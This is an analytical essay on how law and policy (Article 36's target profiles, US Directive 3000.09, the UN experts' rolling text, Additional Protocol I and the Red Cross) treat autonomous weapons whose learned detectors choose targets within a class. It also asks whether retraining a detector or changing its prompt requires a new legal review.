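Almost everything known about these weapons comes from people with a stake in what is reported. Ukrainian officials and experts supplied the technical findings on both Russian drones, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons against civilians. Many outlets covered the Zaporizhzhia findings, but Meduza, The Insider and CNN Brasil all draw on the same newspaper article, so their agreement adds little evidence. Only the strike itself and the make of the computer have outside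 support. The list of target categories, which matters most for the target class, is based on what the Ukrainian experts say they read.

The main technical source on the Swedish case is a company that sells the software. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release on the three-day event mentions about 20 start-ups and technology firms but not the strike. A manufacturer could have many reasons to leave the strike out, so the omission casts little doubt on whether it happened. The omission does leave the public without a second account of how many runs failed, what else was on the range, or how the software ranked the other objects.

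## Do law and policy treat the target class as fixed?

Legal and policy texts tend to describe autonomous weapons as only finding members of a target category that people have chosen. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this a widespread working assumption. In one of the paper's examples, an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon searches its area for them. The Zaporizhzhia strike was similar in that people reportedly chose the site and left a network to find the propane tank.

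When somebody has written down the parameters that define a target category, it is accurate to say that the operator chooses the category. If a neural network recognises the vehicles, the operator has chosen a word and training has produced the parameters, so it is much less clear that the operator has chosen the category.

### The target profile

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed in 2019 that states write rules around the target profile, which it defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. (The group shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons.) A weapon with a target profile attacks a kind of thing whenever and wherever its sensors find a match, whereas an ordinary bomb strikes at a time and place that a person has chosen.

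The group's simplest example is a landmine. An anti-personnel mine may explode when anything heavier than 10 kilograms presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when the weight is above 150 kilograms. The intended targets are people or vehicles, but the profile is only a weight, and many other things are that heavy. In another example, a weapon targets vehicles by their engine heat, although the commander wants to hit only armoured vehicles. The commander has to know that civilian cars also match the profile before judging whether to use the weapon in a given place.

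A learned detector fits the definition, because the condition for applying force is that the network, with its present weights and prompt, scores an object above the threshold. The paper also covers profiles that a system builds for itself, and several layers of processing between the raw signal and the match. In the terms used earlier, the profile is the rule, and the intended targets are the extension the commander meant.

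But the group also expects operators to learn from the profile how a weapon will behave, and a learned profile serves this purpose badly. A figure like 10 kilograms is easy to understand, but no one can read the boundary of "vehicle" from a file of model weights, and replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym can move that boundary.

The group's proposals would prohibit weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force, weapons whose conditions people cannot effectively understand, and weapons that target people. A detector that kept learning in flight would break the rule against changing conditions. A frozen detector would not, and many would also pass the rule on understanding if good test results are enough, but probably none would if people have to know where the detector's boundary lies.

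### Groups that an operator selects

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Sari still cited the directive's January 2023 version in the second half of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, so a revision may follow.

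The drone's classification depends largely on the meaning of "groups". A group could be three trucks that an operator has seen on a screen and selected, which the detector only has to find again. If "military vehicles in this valley" also counts as a group, the operator has chosen only a description, and the detector determines which objects fit it. On that broader reading, a drone ordered to "loiter until a vehicle is detected, then engage" would be only semi-autonomous. The word "specific" favours the narrower reading but doesn't settle the question.

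A paper that the United States submitted to UN talks in 2025 also points to the narrower reading. In it, the United States explains that an operator who fires a homing missile that locks on after launch generally expects it to find the intended target. Sari adds that if the missile's settings let it attack any member of a class within a search area, it comes closer to selecting its own targets. An operator who sends a drone to loiter until a vehicle turns up usually has no particular vehicle in mind.

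### The UN experts' text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts drafted a "rolling text", so called because the chair kept revising it. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the statement that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

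The June 2026 version, as Sari quotes it, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Under the next subparagraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have chosen the class of target, described as "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It does not count if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

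This raises the same problem as the directive, since military vehicles in a valley are a group in the ordinary sense. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, addressed it in September 2026, shortly before the experts adopted their final report. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he explained that a "specific group" is one the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class from which the system chooses the objects to attack is not such a group, so naming a class does not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. In another United Nations transcript, Nigeria supports adding "specific" for clarity.

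On this reading, an officer who approves the words "military vehicle" has not selected a target. The chair also noted that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. Makers therefore could not take a drone out of the category by saying they expect an operator to pick each target.

The text is much vaguer about what the machine matches objects against. In September 2025 the experts considered defining identification as matching a person or object against "a pre-determined target profile". That definition might have forced states to discuss who determines a learned profile, and when, but the December text dropped it. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the experts' debates, ranging from a sensor detecting that something is there to a lawyer classifying an object as a military target. States can therefore agree that a weapon "identifies"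 its targets while disagreeing about most of what that involves.

The June text states that the critical functions of these weapons should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Recording the detector's configuration would help make them traceable. It would do less for the other three requirements, because the record shows which network made a match but not why.

The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) presented the result as an agreement among all 128 states on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The report is not a treaty, however, and Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations.

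The treaty's review conference in November could have started negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the week, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in the early hours of 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status are still open. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback. Russia or the United States can still veto any later step towards binding rules, so the experts' wording on classes and groups remains a reference text for now.

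### The duty to verify the object attacked

Existing law is stricter about the object attacked. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military objectives. The rule is also part of customary law. Sari, a professor at the University of Exeter, argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object about to be attacked, not to its category. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but that does not show whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

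The argument rests partly on the treaty's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and partly on case law. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, over attacks in the Bosnian war, appeal judges required the status of those attacked to be established case by case. They refused to treat an attack as lawful on the basis of the kind of area where it took place.

Sari divides the duty into four elements and shows who would carry out each one for two weapons. The first, the Harpy, searches an area for enemy radars. The second is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that uses deep learning to recognise targets. A pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE bomb, but Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch.

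| Element of the duty | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon picks up radar signals in its area | The weapon searches with a camera and detects possible targets |
| Assessing how reliable it is | It compares each signal with a stored library | It compares each object with features learned in training |
| Legal characterisation: deciding what is a military objective | People do this before launch, for hostile air-defence radars | People do this before launch, for the permitted classes |
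| Individuation: confirming that this object is a lawful target | The weapon does this when a signal matches | The weapon ranks the matches, tracks one and confirms it before striking |

People also set the required confidence level in advance for both weapons and can supply some of the information. The important difference is that the Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile signal, the feature that defines the class, while the other weapon relies on learned features that stand in for the legal category. Its reliability therefore depends on how closely those features follow that category. Sari adds that if a system adjusts its own profiles or thresholds as it learns, it becomes hard to tell whether it is applying a legal decision or making a new one.

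The gap is even wider for the running formula. An air-defence radar is a military target by its nature, so a lawyer could approve "hostile air-defence radar" as a class before launch. But no lawyer could approve "vehicle", because most trucks become military targets only through their use, and a camera often can't show what a truck is used for.

In both examples, the operator has no particular object to verify when activating the weapon. Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil the duty to verify at that point. The same applies to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing the target and its surroundings. The weapon could send its data to a person, which is slow, or make the assessment itself, which current systems cannot do well enough.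 Designers could also make it abort the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, but that would rule out many attacks.

### The Red Cross position

According to Sari, who draws on a 2026 paper on selected legal issues, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. The Red Cross accepts that machines can perform some technical tasks. But in its view, whether an object is a military objective depends on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture.

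An autonomous weapon selects its target after activation, so the Red Cross concludes that people must make their legal assessment beforehand. Whoever activates the weapon must assess every possible strike throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The Red Cross wants limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces use these weapons, because nobody could make that assessment without such limits.

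Sari objects that this position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it allows only people to make the legal determinations, and one of these concerns an object that the weapon has yet to find. The Red Cross does not claim that all such weapons are unlawful, but if some can be lawful, a machine must be allowed to carry out part of the verification. Sari accepts this and argues that all four elements may be delegated to a machine, provided that it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm. Where people could feasibly verify targets better, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal.

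The Red Cross can avoid this problem in some places. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to a stretch of sea where surveillance has found only enemy warships. Anything the weapon could select there is a lawful target, so the commander can complete the assessment before launch without knowing which ship it will hit. Sari could answer that the commander has then determined a specific group, and that the weapon no longer counts as autonomous. In that case, much of the dispute is about whether to call the weapon autonomous. Over a town, nobody can check every object in advance, so Sari is right that something remains to be verified after launch.

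Sari suggests that a machine applies the legal presumption protecting civilians in cases of doubt if it holds fire below a set confidence level. This works only if the machine's confidence roughly matches how often it is correct, which is often not the case. The required level of certainty varies by country. Norway's manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France requires "reasonable certainty". In the earlier example with few real targets, only 14% of reports were correct, so an attack based on a report alone would fail even Norway's test. Over the road full of army trucks, such an attack would pass that test. This difference supports the Red Cross's call for limits on where forces use such weapons.

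### A retrained detector and a new prompt

Suppose an officer approves a drone that attacks "military vehicles". In one case, engineers then retrain its detector without changing those words. In the other, an operator changes the prompt to "vehicle" but keeps the same network. The last two columns are inferences from the wording of each text.

| Text | Retrained detector, same words | Same detector, prompt now "vehicle" |
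|---|---|---|
| Article 36's proposals | The ban on self-changing systems does not apply, because people made the change, but users have to understand the new profile | The same |
| Directive 3000.09 | The group keeps its name, so the weapon stays in the same category | The operator has named another group, but the weapon stays in the same category |
| UN experts' text | The weapon is still autonomous | The weapon is still autonomous, with a new set of potential targets |
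| Red Cross paper | The user has to reassess all possible strikes before the next activation | The same, and a change in mid-flight would undo the assessment made at activation |
| Sari's analysis | The legal characterisation stands, but somebody has to establish afresh how reliable the matching is | The operator needs a new legal characterisation, and "vehicle" is not a class of military objectives |

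Neither change has much effect on how the definitions in the directive and the UN text apply, because they are meant to sort weapons into categories. The changes matter more under the rules about conduct, which allow the class to change but require people to think again when it does. People can do that only if somebody tells them the class has changed.

### Does an update need a new review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review presumably covers the detector. Sari shows that military manuals generally count the parts a weapon directly needs to work as part of the weapon system, and Australia's guide to these reviews includes the equipment a weapon needs to function as intended. It is harder to say when a reviewed weapon becomes a new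 one, since new detector weights can change what it attacks without changing its hardware.

The September report seems to leave much of this to each state. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, declared that each state would conduct the reviews under its own obligations and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. On that understanding, a state could treat retraining as routine maintenance, and other states would have little chance of checking. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, stressed that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty and asked for this part of the text to become the basis for binding rules.

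The US directive requires a system that changes after its operational tests to go through verification and testing again. This is an engineering check, not a legal review, but it would cover a retrained detector. It would cover a new prompt only if typing a new word counts as a change to the system rather than ordinary use of it.

A change in what the detector accepts would be a better trigger for a new legal review than every update. If every update required a full review, a force that retrains its detectors each week would either ignore the rule or stop fixing errors, including errors that put civilians at risk. Without repeat reviews, the weapon in the field would gradually become different from the one that was approved. The tests described earlier list the objects that an update adds or removes, which would give lawyers something concrete to review. Any prompt outside a tested list could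 count as a new configuration.

### How much human choice is enough?

If an officer chooses only the target class and a detector identifies the targets, no person is responsible for checking that they belong to that class. The most permissive view is that the law needs no human choice beyond naming the class. Officers have long given orders such as "attack the tanks on the ridge" and relied on others to recognise the tanks. But a soldier who opens fire also has legal duties, unlike a detector. The British manual that Sari cites extends responsibility for precautions from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who fire on their own initiative.

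Another view is that testing and review can fill that gap. Sari comes close to this view by treating the question as one of how well the machine performs. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that the United States largely favours leaving controls to individual states under existing law. The advantage of this view is that it treats recognition as measurable. But each test result applies only to one set of weights, one phrase and one kind of landscape, and the armed force that wants the weapon would normally run the tests.

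Campaigners and the Red Cross want firmer limits. The campaign group Article 36 wants to ban weapons that people cannot effectively understand, and to legally require users to control where and for how long a weapon operates. The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people directly, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

A ban on learned profiles would be hard to justify solely on the grounds that they are unintelligible. The anti-personnel mine has about the most intelligible profile of any weapon, a single number, yet either a soldier or a child can set it off. A detector whose boundary nobody can state might make far fewer mistakes. But an intelligible profile lets the commander foresee the mistakes, and without one the commander needs some other protection. Article 36 notes that cruder profiles may need stricter controls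 on where a weapon operates. The same principle would suit learned detectors. The less anyone can establish about what a detector will accept, the smaller the area and the shorter the time in which it should be allowed to trigger an attack.
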